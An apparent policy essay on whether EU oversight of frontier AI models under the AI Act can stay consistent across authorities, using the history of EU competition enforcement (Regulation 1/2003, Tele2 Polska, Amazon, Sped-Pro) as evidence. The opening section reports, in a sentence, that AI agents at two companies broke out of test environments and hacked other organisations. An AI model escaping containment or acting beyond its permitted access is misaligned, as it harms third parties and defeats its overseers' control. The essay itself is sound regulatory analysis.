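# Can national authorities keep oversight of frontier AI models consistent? Lessons from EU competition law

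## The question and the rules behind it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make these models by training very large neural networks on text, images and other data. They sell access to the public and to other businesses, which build their own products on the models. The European Union's main AI law is the AI Act, a 2024 regulation with separate rules for the models and for the products. The rules on models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). By early December the European Commission, the EU's executive body, was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). AI agents at both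 companies had broken out of their test environments over the summer and hacked other organisations.

Under the AI Act, the Commission alone supervises the companies that make general-purpose models, while authorities in the 27 member states supervise most AI products. The EU similarly divided enforcement of its competition rules in 2004, when it gave most of the work to national authorities under Regulation 1/2003 and set up a network to keep their decisions consistent. The question is whether that experience gives reason to expect inconsistent, captured or missing oversight of frontier AI. Because national authorities do not currently supervise model makers, problems could arise where their work meets the Commission's as easily as among the national authorities themselves.

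### Which models the law counts

"Frontier" is a relative term. *Data on AI Models*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI, applies the term only to models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released, so the threshold rises as developers train models with more compute. The nearest category in the AI Act is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", which a model must meet two conditions to qualify for.

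The model must first be a general-purpose AI model, meaning that it can competently do many tasks and developers can build it into many products. The Commission's rule of thumb, as summarised in CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, is that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can produce text, audio, images or video. A floating-point operation is one basic calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total for a training run is a rough measure of how much computing went into the model.

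The model must also present systemic risk. The Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97*, covers risks that stem specifically from the high-impact capabilities of these models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", as when a flaw in one model reappears in every product that other firms build on it.

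The current text of the European Commission's *Article 51* gives two ways for a model to enter the category. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which assessors judge with technical tools and benchmarks. The second is for the Commission to designate the model as equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models. A supercomputer running at a billion billion operations a second would need about 116 days to do that much computation. A provider can challenge this presumption by arguing from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose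 AI models* (2025) on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge.

In December 2024 the European Commission, in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, described the category as the most advanced models of the moment plus any with equivalent impact, and noted that a handful of companies made them. The fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP now fits that description less well. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list that stops at about mid-2025, has 33 publicly disclosed models above the threshold. Those with a compute figure range from Inflection-2, at 1.0 × 10²⁵, to Grok-3, at about 46 times as much. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. Article 51 obliges the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. National governments and experts had asked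 for an update, but as of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The legal category therefore includes many models behind the frontier, which adds to the supervisor's workload.

Outsiders also have trouble telling which models are above the threshold. Epoch AI had to infer many of its figures from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models of known size. It could not rule out that another 22 models were above the threshold. A supervisor depends heavily on what the provider discloses, and 27 national supervisors would depend on it as much as a single one does.

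### Models and systems

The Act regulates a model separately from an "AI system", which is roughly the product that a person or business uses. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, says that models are essential components of systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own", because they need further parts such as a user interface. In early 2023, GPT-3.5 was a model and ChatGPT, the chatbot that ran on it, was a system. If a bank builds a credit-scoring tool on somebody else's model, the tool is also a system and the bank is its provider. A provider is the body that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A company that sells a chatbot running on its own model is the provider of both the model and the system, and has the duties that apply to each.

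In practice, the boundary between an AI model and an AI system is blurry. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It found 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms but only 43 of an AI model, many of which described a model only by its relation to a system. The paper proposes a clearer distinction for today's neural networks, in which the model is the architecture plus the trained parameters (the numbers the network learned), and the system is the model plus everything around it, including the interface that handles inputs and outputs. This distinction has no legal force, but it is a workable way to sort most cases.

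The sorting determines who is responsible. Suppose a chatbot gives a user dangerous medical advice. The cause could lie in the trained parameters, in the instructions that the product's maker wrote for the model, or in a filter that somebody left out. A Chinese court had to decide a question of this kind in the AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues discuss. It convicted the app's developers over obscene output because it found that their own components had drawn it out of the underlying model. The same paper describes how the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used in training, then let it return once OpenAI had added disclosures. That remedy applied to the service and not to the model, where the data may well have stayed.

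### How EU law reaches a company

For most EU law, the EU enacts the rules and the member states implement, apply and enforce them, as an October 2025 analysis for the European Parliament set out. Directives need a national law first and give governments considerable discretion. Regulations bind directly in every member state from the day they enter into force, according to a *Landscape Review* by the European Court of Auditors. Both the AI Act and Regulation 1/2003 are regulations, so every authority works from the same text. Differences have to come from how officials read and apply that text, and from how much money and staff they have.

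Two EU institutions back up the national bodies, the Commission and the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. The European Commission's *Applying EU law* explains that the Commission, as "guardian of the treaties", takes steps against a country that might not have applied EU law correctly. These steps target the government, so they are a roundabout way to correct a single bad decision about a single company. In a few fields the Commission can also proceed against companies itself, and competition law is the classic example. The Court of Justice makes the final decision on what an EU rule means. National courts send it questions of interpretation, and its answers bind authorities throughout the EU. But it can only answer once somebody has brought a case, and that often takes years.

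The AI Act departs from the usual pattern for models and largely keeps it for systems. The Commission supervises model providers through its AI Office because expertise is best pooled at EU level, according to the European Commission's *Recital 162*. By default, national market surveillance authorities supervise systems and can inspect documentation and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved part of this work to the AI Office. Under the amended text, the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office alone supervises a system if the same company or group made both the system and its underlying model, or if the system forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The rule for systems and models with the same maker has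 exceptions. National authorities still supervise, among others, AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice, as well as certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The AI Office therefore now supervises ChatGPT, while a national authority supervises a recruitment tool that a small firm builds on OpenAI's model.

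### Four ways divided oversight can fail

Divergence means that different authorities apply the same rule to materially the same facts and reach different outcomes. Two national authorities would diverge if they examined the same version of a recruitment tool and one ordered its maker to withdraw it for lack of human oversight while the other found nothing wrong. But if the tool works well in Spanish and badly in Finnish, the facts differ materially, and a ban in Finland alone may be correct.

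When authorities differ, some firms and complainants will forum shop, meaning they choose, or arrange to fall under, the authority they expect to treat them best. An AI company might put its European headquarters in a country whose regulator has four staff and has never fined anyone. A rival might take its complaint to whichever authority is known for quick injunctions. Both need a rule that ties the case to something they control, such as an address, and a difference between authorities that is worth exploiting.

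Capture is harder to see from outside. It means that an authority serves the interests of a firm, an industry or a government instead of the purpose of the law. Suppose a minister hopes to attract a large data centre and hints that the regulator should delay an inquiry into the company behind it. The regulator can comply by not opening the inquiry, without any change in the rules. National pride could have the same effect. Mistral, of France, is the only EU company on Epoch AI's list, and the French government might well want it to succeed. A single EU-level supervisor would also be open to pressure, and its decisions could look consistent even if it gave in.

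The last failure is a gap, where no authority has both the legal power and the practical means to act on some conduct. For example, a small firm's hospital assistant might give wrong doses because of a fault in another company's model. The national authority has power over the assistant but cannot examine the model. The Commission can, but it finds that the model's maker has met its own duties, and it has no power over the assistant. There may be a real gap in the cases that the Commission is now looking at. The Act exempts research, and Stanciuc reports that legal experts doubted in October that it covered the two companies' incidents, since both happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans think that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

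### Why consistency weighs more for a frontier model

The standard reason for consistency, which the Commission gives in its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act, is that different responses by national authorities could fragment the internal market. This is a concern about business, and it applies to products such as toys and tractors as much as to AI.

Frontier models raise a further problem because the same trained parameters serve every member state at once. If a competition authority is lenient with a cartel of local builders, the people who overpay live mostly in that country. If an authority with the power to clear a frontier model wrongly accepted the provider's safety case, people in all 27 countries would be exposed to the risk, including those whose regulators would have rejected it. Once a company has published a model's parameters for download, nobody can recall them.

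The second problem is conflicting orders. A provider can manage some conflicts by switching a service off in one country, as happened in Italy in 2023, or by showing users different warnings depending on where they are. But if one authority ordered a provider to retrain a model and delete the original, and another ordered it to preserve the original as evidence, tailoring the service to each country would not satisfy both. Even where a provider could maintain separate national versions, the cost would push it to follow the strictest order everywhere, so one country's regulator would set the rule for the other 26.

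This is a strong argument for having one decision-maker per model, and the EU has accepted it. But a single supervisor has no second authority to notice its mistakes, so a wrong decision applies as uniformly as a correct one would.

### What competition law can and cannot show

Enforcement of the AI Act has barely begun, so warnings about inconsistency are mostly predictions. Most of the duties that national authorities will check, those for "high-risk" systems such as recruitment tools, do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2026) notes researchers' concern that enforcement could be uneven because so much of it remains decentralised. The briefing predates the Digital Omnibus, which has since taken some enforcement away from national authorities.

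National authorities and the Commission have applied the same competition rules side by side for more than two decades, within the same treaties and under the same Court of Justice. Some of the companies are also the same. Google and Meta have faced competition cases at both levels, and *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (The Star, 2025) lists them among the makers of models under the new AI rules, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Competition law is therefore a good place to check whether large technology firms have been able to play one European authority off against another.

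The comparison has a serious weakness. Outside merger control, competition authorities mostly deal with conduct that has already happened, by investigating a cartel or an abuse, ordering it to stop and imposing a fine. Oversight of frontier AI is meant to work before harm occurs. Providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks and report incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A court can reduce an excessive fine five years later, but an appeal does not help much if an authority missed a dangerous capability before release. The competition record is therefore better evidence of which authority ends up with a case, and of how far authorities disagree, than of whether any of them would act in time.

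## How competition enforcement was handed to national authorities in 2004

From 1962 to 2004, the Commission held the decisive power in much of EU competition enforcement, as it now does in the supervision of general-purpose AI models. The EU gave up that system largely because the Commission could not keep up with the work. The history therefore shows a risk of central supervision, and it also provides evidence about supervision divided among several authorities.

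### Regulation 17 and the Commission's monopoly

EU competition law rests on two articles of the treaty. Article 101 prohibits agreements between firms that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. Article 102 prohibits a dominant firm from abusing its position. Older documents call them Articles 85 and 86, or 81 and 82. The third paragraph of Article 101 makes an exception for agreements that do enough good to make up for the restriction. Suppose a German maker of dishwashers promises a French dealer that it will supply nobody else in France. The promise restricts competition, but without it dealers might not invest in showrooms and repair staff. If buyers benefit too, the exception may apply.

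The governments that negotiated the treaty in the 1950s could not agree on how this exception should work, according to the European Commission's *White Paper on Modernisation of the Rules Implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999). Some wanted every agreement that met the conditions to be lawful automatically, while others wanted agreements to stay void until a public authority approved them. The treaty left the choice to later legislation, and in 1962 Regulation 17 introduced a system of prior approval in which only the Commission could grant exemptions. For most types of agreement, a firm that wanted an exemption had to notify the Commission, and the exemption could not cover any period before the date of notification.

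Enforcement was centralised for good reasons. Of the six founding members, Italy and Luxembourg had no competition law, and only Germany and France prohibited restrictive agreements outright. National courts had little experience of competition law. The Commission knew little about the markets and relied on notifications for information. The AI Act centralises the supervision of models in Brussels for much the same reason, that expertise is best pooled.

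### Why the old system failed

By 1967 the Commission had accumulated 37,450 cases. Each formal exemption required it to investigate, publish a notice inviting comments, consult a committee of national officials and publish the decision. By the 1990s it had to publish each decision in 11 languages. The Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, had warned in 1961 that the paperwork could keep the Commission from examining agreements seriously.

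The Commission coped by making fewer formal decisions. It declared minor agreements outside the prohibition and exempted whole categories of agreement by regulation ("block exemptions"). From the early 1970s it also sent "comfort letters", in which a director told a firm informally that its agreement appeared to be in order. By the late 1990s the Commission was closing over 90% of notifications informally. Formal decisions accounted for only about 6% of the cases closed between 1988 and 1998. Comfort letters did not bind national courts, and competitors rarely had a chance to comment before one was sent.

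Notifications were also a poor way to find serious wrongdoing, since price-fixing cartels do not notify their agreements to the Commission. In more than 35 years, the Commission issued only nine decisions prohibiting a notified agreement that nobody had complained about. Investigations that it began on its own initiative made up 13% of new cases between 1988 and 1998. Firms had also learned to stall national investigations by notifying their agreements to the Commission. They could do this because national authorities could apply the prohibition but not the exception. If the Commission then opened proceedings, the national authority lost its jurisdiction.

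Enlargement threatened to make all this worse. Regulation 17 dated from when the Community had six member countries. By 1999 it had fifteen, and much of central and eastern Europe was waiting to join. The Commission had about 153 officials investigating competition cases, compared with about 1,222 in the member states, though it cautioned that these figures were only indicative.

The AI Office has far fewer files than the Commission had. Even the highest forecast for 2028, 306 models, is less than a hundredth of the Commission's 1967 backlog. But a frontier model takes far more work to assess than a dealership contract. When the Commission was overloaded, it went on clearing agreements but did so by private letter. An overstretched supervisor of AI models could similarly fall back on informal assurances that outsiders cannot check.

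### The 1999 proposal and the objections to it

In the White Paper, the Commission considered milder reforms, including sharing the power to exempt with national authorities. Each case could have gone to the country where its effects were centred, or cases could have been divided by the firms' turnover. The Commission objected that sharing out the notifications would not reduce their number. It proposed instead to abolish notification and let the exception apply directly. Firms would judge their own agreements, and authorities and courts would check them afterwards.

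The Commission wanted to keep prior approval for joint ventures in which firms combine their production and invest heavily, because they would be difficult to unravel later. It argued that firms could safely judge their other agreements themselves because 35 years of decisions had made the rules predictable. Neither argument supports relying on after-the-fact checks for frontier AI, since a model's parameters cannot be recalled once published and the AI Act has hardly any precedents yet.

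The most obvious objection to the plan was that several authorities could make contradictory decisions in the same case. The Commission replied that it would still write the block exemptions and guidelines, and would set precedents through its own decisions. It would also keep the power to take a case away from a national authority if the two risked diverging on policy, and national courts would have a duty to avoid conflicts with the Commission's decisions.

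Another fear was "renationalisation", meaning that national authorities would gradually return to applying their own countries' laws, which would also encourage forum shopping. The Commission used this argument against dividing cases by turnover. Its own plan was open to the same objection unless national authorities were required to apply EU law, and in 1999 seven of the fifteen member states had not given their authorities the power to do so.

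Some also doubted the authorities in the countries about to join. The Commission acknowledged that these countries' administrations were "still not very familiar" with markets and free enterprise, and that many of their dominant firms were former state monopolies. Its plan would at least spare them from running notification systems. The Commission also argued that national authorities in general knew their local markets and were closer to complainants. These points about workload and knowledge are reasonable, but they do not explain why a new authority would stand up to a former state monopoly with friends in government.

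### Regulation 1/2003, step by step

The Council, where the member states' ministers meet, adopted Regulation 1/2003 in December 2002. It took effect on 1 May 2004, the day ten new countries joined the EU. To see how it works, suppose a Spanish and a Portuguese cement maker agree not to sell in each other's country, and the Spanish competition authority finds out.

The two firms may argue that their agreement qualifies for the exception. Before 2004, only the Commission could accept that argument. Now the Spanish authority decides the point itself. CVCE's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003 (16 December 2002)* (2003), a page in an archive on European integration, calls this a "directly applicable exception system". The firms can no longer stall the authority by notifying the Commission of their agreement.

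Article 3 determines which law the authority applies. The agreement may affect trade between Spain and Portugal, so if the authority applies Spanish competition law, it must also apply Article 101 of the treaty. Member states may keep stricter rules for what a firm does on its own, but the EU standard prevails for agreements. Article 3 was the Regulation's main response to the fear of renationalisation. Its weak point is the phrase "may affect trade between Member States", because an authority that sees no such effect can apply national law alone. The European Commission's *Summary report of NCA feedback on the evaluation of Regulations 1/2003* (2024) records complaints from some national competition authorities (NCAs) that the Regulation does not define this test more closely.

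Under Article 5, the authority can order the firms to end the infringement, impose temporary measures while it investigates, accept binding commitments, or impose fines and other penalties under national law. If it finds that the conditions for a prohibition are not met, it can decide "that there are no grounds for action" on its part. The Regulation gave every authority the same substantive rules but left procedure and penalties largely to each country.

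### Why a national authority cannot clear a firm

That last provision led to a dispute in Poland. The head of the Polish competition office had investigated Telekomunikacja Polska, a dominant telephone company, and found no abuse. He issued a decision under Polish law stating that the company had not restricted competition, and closed the EU part of the case without ruling on it. A competitor, Tele2 Polska, challenged the decision, and a Polish court annulled it. An appeal court agreed, holding that he should also have declared that there was no infringement of EU law. Poland's Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice whether a national authority could make such a declaration.

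A national authority cannot formally clear a company of breaking EU competition law, according to the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 3 May 2011* (2011), known as Tele2 Polska. Article 5 of Regulation 1/2003 lets the authority say only that it has no grounds for action. Article 10 reserves to the Commission the power to declare that the prohibitions do not apply, and the Regulation's preamble envisages such declarations only in exceptional cases. Poland therefore could not apply its rule requiring a formal clearance. The Court was concerned that a national clearance might prevent the Commission from finding an infringement later, because of the principle that nobody should face proceedings twice for the same offence. Advocate General Mazák, who advised the Court, thought it might block other national authorities too, as MediaLaws' *Negative decisions on the merits”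 pursuant to Regulation No 1/2003/EC* explains.

The competition law blog Chillin'Competition criticised the judgment in *The Perverse Effects of the Court's Ruling in Tele2 Polska* (2011), noting that the Commission had never used its own power to declare that there was no infringement. The *Support Study for the Evaluation of Regulations 1/2003 and 773/2004* (Steppe, Devroe and colleagues, 2024) lists no such declaration among the Commission's decisions up to 2022. In practice, a firm that has done nothing wrong therefore has little prospect of getting an official statement saying so under EU law.

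Under the resulting system, a strict authority can condemn a firm's conduct, but a lenient one cannot clear it on behalf of the others. If the same rule applied to frontier AI, a national regulator that was satisfied with a model's safety could not bind the others to its view. But the rule would not require the others to act, so if the first regulator closed its case and nobody else opened one, the company could carry on much as if it had been cleared. The rule also would not protect a company that satisfied 26 authorities from losing before the 27th.

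### What the authorities have produced since 2004

In September 2024 the Commission published an evaluation of the whole system. According to the press release reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024), the Commission and the national authorities had together adopted more than 1,650 decisions under the EU rules, and the national authorities had adopted over 85% of them. The Commission had adopted 225 by August 2024.

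The evaluation's support study, by a Deloitte-led consortium, explains how its researchers counted. Steppe and colleagues found the following decisions from May 2004 to December 2022.

| Type of decision | National authorities | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | 1,013 | 163 |
| Commitments made binding | 356 | 52 |
| Temporary measures | 51 | left out of the count |
| Mixed or unknown | 50 | none |
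| Total | 1,470 | 215 |

The total in the national column is slightly inflated because it includes the United Kingdom up to its departure from the EU in January 2020, as well as temporary measures, which the researchers left out of the Commission's column. Without these, the 27 current member states have 1,331 decisions, still 86% of the combined total. The researchers also had to fit different legal systems into the same categories, so criminal convictions in Irish courts count as prohibition decisions. They relied on public data and gave the national authorities a chance to check it, but the authorities could not guarantee its accuracy.

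Decentralisation clearly increased the volume of enforcement. National authorities and their British counterparts issued 931 prohibition decisions under EU law between 2007 and 2022. The Commission issued 127 in the same years, compared with 121 between 1988 and 2003. In 1999 it had expected its own prohibitions to "increase substantially" once it no longer had to process notifications, but by this count they barely rose. The comparison leaves out cases the Commission has since closed with commitments, and does not account for how large or difficult the cases were. More than half of the Commission's 215 decisions concerned cartels, which the old system was bad at finding. Most of those cases began when a cartel member confessed in return for leniency.

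The figures are less clear on renationalisation. The full count, which includes national decisions that did not apply EU law, is 2,707 prohibition and commitment decisions across the 27 countries. Only 49.2% of them applied EU law. Many of the rest presumably dealt with local matters that EU law does not cover, such as price-fixing among driving schools in one town. But the count does not separate those cases from any in which an authority should have applied EU law and did not.

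The totals also do not show whether every authority did its share of the work. The 1,331 decisions average about 49 per country, or fewer than three a year, but a handful of authorities could have made nearly all of them. The count excludes cases that an authority never opened, and a captured authority would probably have many of those.

The number of decisions is even weaker evidence of consistency, since decisions can contradict one another. The evaluation judged the system by its effectiveness, efficiency, relevance, coherence and added value for the EU, according to the European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*. On consistency, it relied mainly on opinion. Its material included 43 answers to a public questionnaire, more than 250 interviews with company lawyers and outside counsel, a workshop, and a survey answered by 25 competition authorities. None of these was a systematic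 comparison of how different authorities had decided similar cases.

The European Commission concluded that the rules had achieved uniform application overall. The authorities agreed, although they were partly assessing their own work. They also told the Commission that results had sometimes differed on matters such as standards of evidence, time limits and fines, and that different assessments of similar conduct might reflect different market conditions. Telling real divergence from differences in the facts requires looking at cases in which several authorities examined the same conduct.

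## Who takes a competition case, and whether firms can choose

When a cartel or an abuse affects several countries, more than one authority usually has the power to act on it. The Commission and the national competition authorities share cases and information through the European Competition Network, and use it to decide who takes such a case. The European Commission's *Commission Notice on cooperation within the Network of Competition Authorities* (2004), or Network Notice, sets out the criteria. Forum shopping depends on these criteria, because a firm gains from a lenient authority only if that authority takes its case.

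### How the network allocates a case

An authority is "well placed" to take a case if it meets three conditions. The conduct must substantially affect competition in its territory, or the firms must have carried it out or started it there. The authority must be able to stop the whole infringement and punish it adequately. It must also be able to gather the evidence, with help from other authorities if necessary.

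Suppose again that a Spanish and a Portuguese cement maker agree to stay out of each other's markets. The agreement would affect both countries, but an order from the Spanish authority might not be enough to restore competition in Portugal or punish the harm done there. Under the Notice, both authorities could therefore act in parallel, each for its own territory. If the firms instead set up a joint venture in Spain that also served Portugal, and kept the documents in Spain, a single Spanish order could be enough and the Spanish authority should act alone. The network tries to give each case to one authority as often as possible.

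The Commission is "particularly well placed" to take a case when the conduct affects competition in more than three member states. This is a presumption, and national authorities keep their power to act until the Commission opens proceedings. The Commission may also take a case because it raises a new issue or is closely linked to other EU rules that the Commission enforces. A frontier model sold throughout the EU would exceed the three-state threshold on the day of its release.

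In most cases, the authority that first receives the complaint or opens the file keeps the case. A national authority must inform the Commission before or just after its first formal investigative step, and the network then normally has two months to agree on any reallocation. After that, a case should move only if the known facts change materially. The Commission can still take over a case in certain circumstances, but had never done so according to *Cooperation between National Competition Authorities* (2024), an overview of the case law. Each authority also keeps full discretion not to investigate, so the procedure can settle a dispute between two authorities that want the same case but provides no way to assign one that no authority wants.

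Firms have no right to have their case handled by a particular authority. The Notice treats allocation as "a mere division of labour" among authorities that could all have acted, and nobody can challenge an allocation in court, because it is not a formal legal decision. After five years the Commission reported that authorities had rarely needed to discuss allocation and had resolved those discussions quickly. This is decent evidence that the authorities work well together, but weaker evidence that each case reached the authority best able to handle it.

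### Where a firm still has some choice

Complainants have the most freedom to choose. A company that believes a dominant rival is abusing its position can complain to the authority in any country where it feels the effects, or to the European Commission. If the Commission does not pursue the complaint, the company can insist on a formal rejection and challenge it in the EU courts. The rights of a company that complains to a national authority depend on that country's law.

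A disappointed complainant can also try again with another authority. An authority may reject a complaint because another authority is investigating or has investigated the same conduct, but it does not have to. If the first authority dropped the case for lack of evidence, a second may want to investigate for itself. The evidence that complainants shop around comes from individual cases, such as Sped-Pro's below, which cannot show how common the practice is.

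Members of a cartel can choose which authorities to confess to. Under a leniency programme, a firm that reveals a cartel can escape its fine or have it greatly reduced. An application to one authority does not count as an application to any other, so the Notice advises firms to apply to every authority that might take the case, at the same time if necessary. Applicants also keep some control over how authorities use what they disclose. An authority cannot open its own investigation because it learned of a confession through the network's case notices, and authorities generally need the applicant's consent to pass on what it has told them.

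A firm could therefore confess only to the authority it fears most, but this would be risky because another member of the cartel could confess to the others first. It is usually more sensible to apply to many authorities than to pick a lenient one. The 2019 ECN+ directive made this easier by letting a firm that applies to the Commission over a cartel in more than three countries hold its place in the national queues with a short summary application. The confessions behind the Commission's cartel decisions show that firms use leniency, but not that they chose the Commission for its generosity.

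A firm under investigation has one last option, which is to settle by offering commitments, or binding promises to change its conduct. The authority can accept them and close the case without a fine. If two authorities are interested in the case, the firm has a reason to offer commitments to the more receptive one and hope that the other stands down. Amazon is the best-documented example of a firm trying to keep its case with one authority, though its motive is open to doubt.

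### Amazon's attempt to have one case in Brussels

Many sellers can offer the same product on Amazon, but only one gets the prominent spot known as the Buy Box. In November 2020 the Commission opened an investigation into whether Amazon was using the Buy Box to favour its own offers and those of sellers that paid for its delivery service. The investigation covered the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) except Italy, where the national authority had been investigating similar conduct since April 2019. If the Commission had included Italy, the Italian authority would have had to drop its case, as Lefebvre Giuffrè's *The Amazon case in light of cooperation between the EU Commission* explains.

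Amazon asked the General Court, the lower of the two main EU courts, to annul the exclusion of Italy from the Commission's investigation. It argued that Regulation 1/2003 protected it from parallel proceedings once the Commission had opened an investigation. In October 2021 the court dismissed the action as inadmissible, because opening an investigation is only a preparatory step and excluding Italy did not change Amazon's legal position. The following month, the Italian authority fined Amazon €1.128 billion.

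Amazon's appeal put the Italian decision at risk. In a July 2022 order, *Amazon.com and Others v Commission* (2022), the president of the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed the Italian authority to join the case on the Commission's side. If the exclusion of Italy had legal effects, its lawfulness could determine whether the Italian authority had been entitled to act. An Italian court suspended Amazon's challenge to the fine to wait for the outcome of the appeal, according to Reuters' *Italian court suspends decision on Amazon's record fine appeal* (2022).

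The Court of Justice rejected Amazon's appeal in April 2023. Stibbe's *ECJ accepts carve-out Italy in Commission’s Amazon Buy Box investigation* explains that a company is protected from parallel proceedings only if the Commission and a national authority pursue it for the same conduct, in the same product and geographic market and over the same period. The Commission had left Italy out of its investigation, so it did not overlap with the Italian one. Amazon had no right to have the Commission handle the whole case.

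Outside Italy, the Commission accepted commitments from Amazon instead of imposing a fine. The case suggests that the choice of authority can matter a great deal, and that the company under investigation cannot make that choice. It is weaker evidence that Amazon was looking for a more lenient authority, because Amazon went to court before either authority had reached a decision, and any company would rather defend itself once than twice.

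The law firm Van Bael & Bellis thought the judgment legally sound but regretted its consequences. It argued in *VBB on Competition Law* (2023) that leaving out a country makes sense only if the market there is unusual, and it saw no sign of that here. Otherwise, it said, two investigations will either reach conflicting results or waste resources by reaching the same one. It cited Apple as another example, because the Commission examined the company's payment rules for music streaming apps while the Dutch authority examined very similar rules for dating apps.

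The Commission's 2024 evaluation also found a need to avoid unnecessary parallel investigations, according to the law firm Steptoe. In February 2026, competition commissioner Teresa Ribera said she wanted to address "the risk of fragmented competition law enforcement", as Bonini (2026) reported in *Competition*. Including Italy in the Commission's Amazon case would have avoided the duplication, but then only the Commission would have examined Amazon's conduct there.

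### Sped-Pro and the authority nobody trusts

Sped-Pro, a Polish freight forwarder, complained to the Commission in November 2016 that PKP Cargo, a rail freight company controlled by the Polish state, had abused its dominant position by refusing Sped-Pro a multi-year contract on market terms. The Commission rejected the complaint in August 2019, reasoning that Poland's competition authority was better placed to handle it. Sped-Pro challenged the rejection in court, arguing that neither that authority nor the Polish courts were independent enough to protect it.

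The judges annulled the rejection in February 2022. According to the General Court of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the decision of the Commission rejecting a complaint* (2022), this was the first time the court had considered how rule-of-law problems in a country affect the choice of authority. The court found no clear mistake in how the Commission applied the ordinary criteria, because the case mainly concerned the Polish market and the Polish authority knew the sector well. But before leaving a complaint to a national authority, the Commission must also make sure the authority can adequately protect the complainant's rights.

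The court approved a two-step test borrowed from cases about whether to surrender suspects under a European arrest warrant. The Commission must first ask whether systemic problems in the country create a real risk that its institutions lack independence. If they do, it must ask whether the particular complainant faces that risk.

Sped-Pro had offered specific evidence on the second step. It alleged, among other things, that the head of the Polish authority depended on the government, that the authority had been lenient towards PKP Cargo, and that the Public Prosecutor General had challenged the authority's decisions on the company in court. The Commission lost because it had dismissed all this as unsubstantiated without examining it properly. The court did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

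The judgment gives complainants a slow and uncertain way around an authority that might be captured. Sped-Pro waited more than five years to learn that the Commission had given inadequate reasons. Steptoe notes that when a court annuls the rejection of a complaint, the Commission usually issues a new rejection with better reasons instead of investigating. The test also depends on somebody complaining to the Commission with evidence. A company that benefits from a friendly regulator will not complain, and its customers may not know they have anything to complain about.

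### When a second authority may punish the same conduct

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits trying or punishing anyone twice for the same offence. If courts applied this rule strictly to competition cases, a company could seek out a mild penalty from one authority to prevent others from punishing it. Two judgments in March 2022 limited that possibility, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Duplication of proceedings and penalties of a criminal nature in competition law* (2022) summarises both.

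The German competition authority found that two German sugar producers, Nordzucker and Südzucker, had broken competition law, and it fined Südzucker €195.5 million. Its decision mentioned a telephone call in which the two companies had discussed the Austrian sugar market. The Austrian authority, relying partly on the same call, then sought a fine against Südzucker and a declaration that Nordzucker had also broken the law. The Court held that the mention of the call in the German decision was not enough to block the Austrian case. Austria could punish conduct that had an anticompetitive aim or effect in Austria, unless the German decision had already been based on that aim or effect.

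The Court added that the protection against double jeopardy also covers leniency cases in which the authority can only declare an infringement, not impose a fine. A firm that has confessed can therefore rely on this protection too, within the same territorial limits.

The other case arose within one country, Belgium. In 2011 the postal regulator fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million for a rebate system it considered discriminatory. In 2012 the competition authority fined bpost almost €37.4 million for the same rebates, as an abuse of dominance. A court later annulled the first fine because it found no discrimination, and bpost argued that this final judgment ruled out the second. The Court of Justice held that two authorities may pursue the same facts under different laws if clear rules make this predictable, the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and the total penalty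 fits the seriousness of the offence.

Together the judgments make it harder for a firm to use a lenient outcome from one authority as protection against all the others. For AI, bpost is probably the closer parallel, since one chatbot incident could breach both the AI Act and data protection law. Nordzucker is harder to apply to AI because sugar sales in Austria and Germany are easy to tell apart, while a flaw in a model is the same in every country. If courts took the same approach to AI fines, an authority that punished a company for harm throughout the EU could prevent the others from punishing it again, even if the first fine was very small.

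### The average authority and the most lenient one

Consistency is difficult with 27 authorities, even if each is usually right. Suppose that each judges the same conduct and has a 95% chance of applying the rule correctly, independently of the others. The probability that all 27 get it right is 0.95²⁷, or about 25%, and on average 1.35 authorities would get it wrong. For a 95% chance that all 27 are right, each would have to be right about 99.8% of the time.

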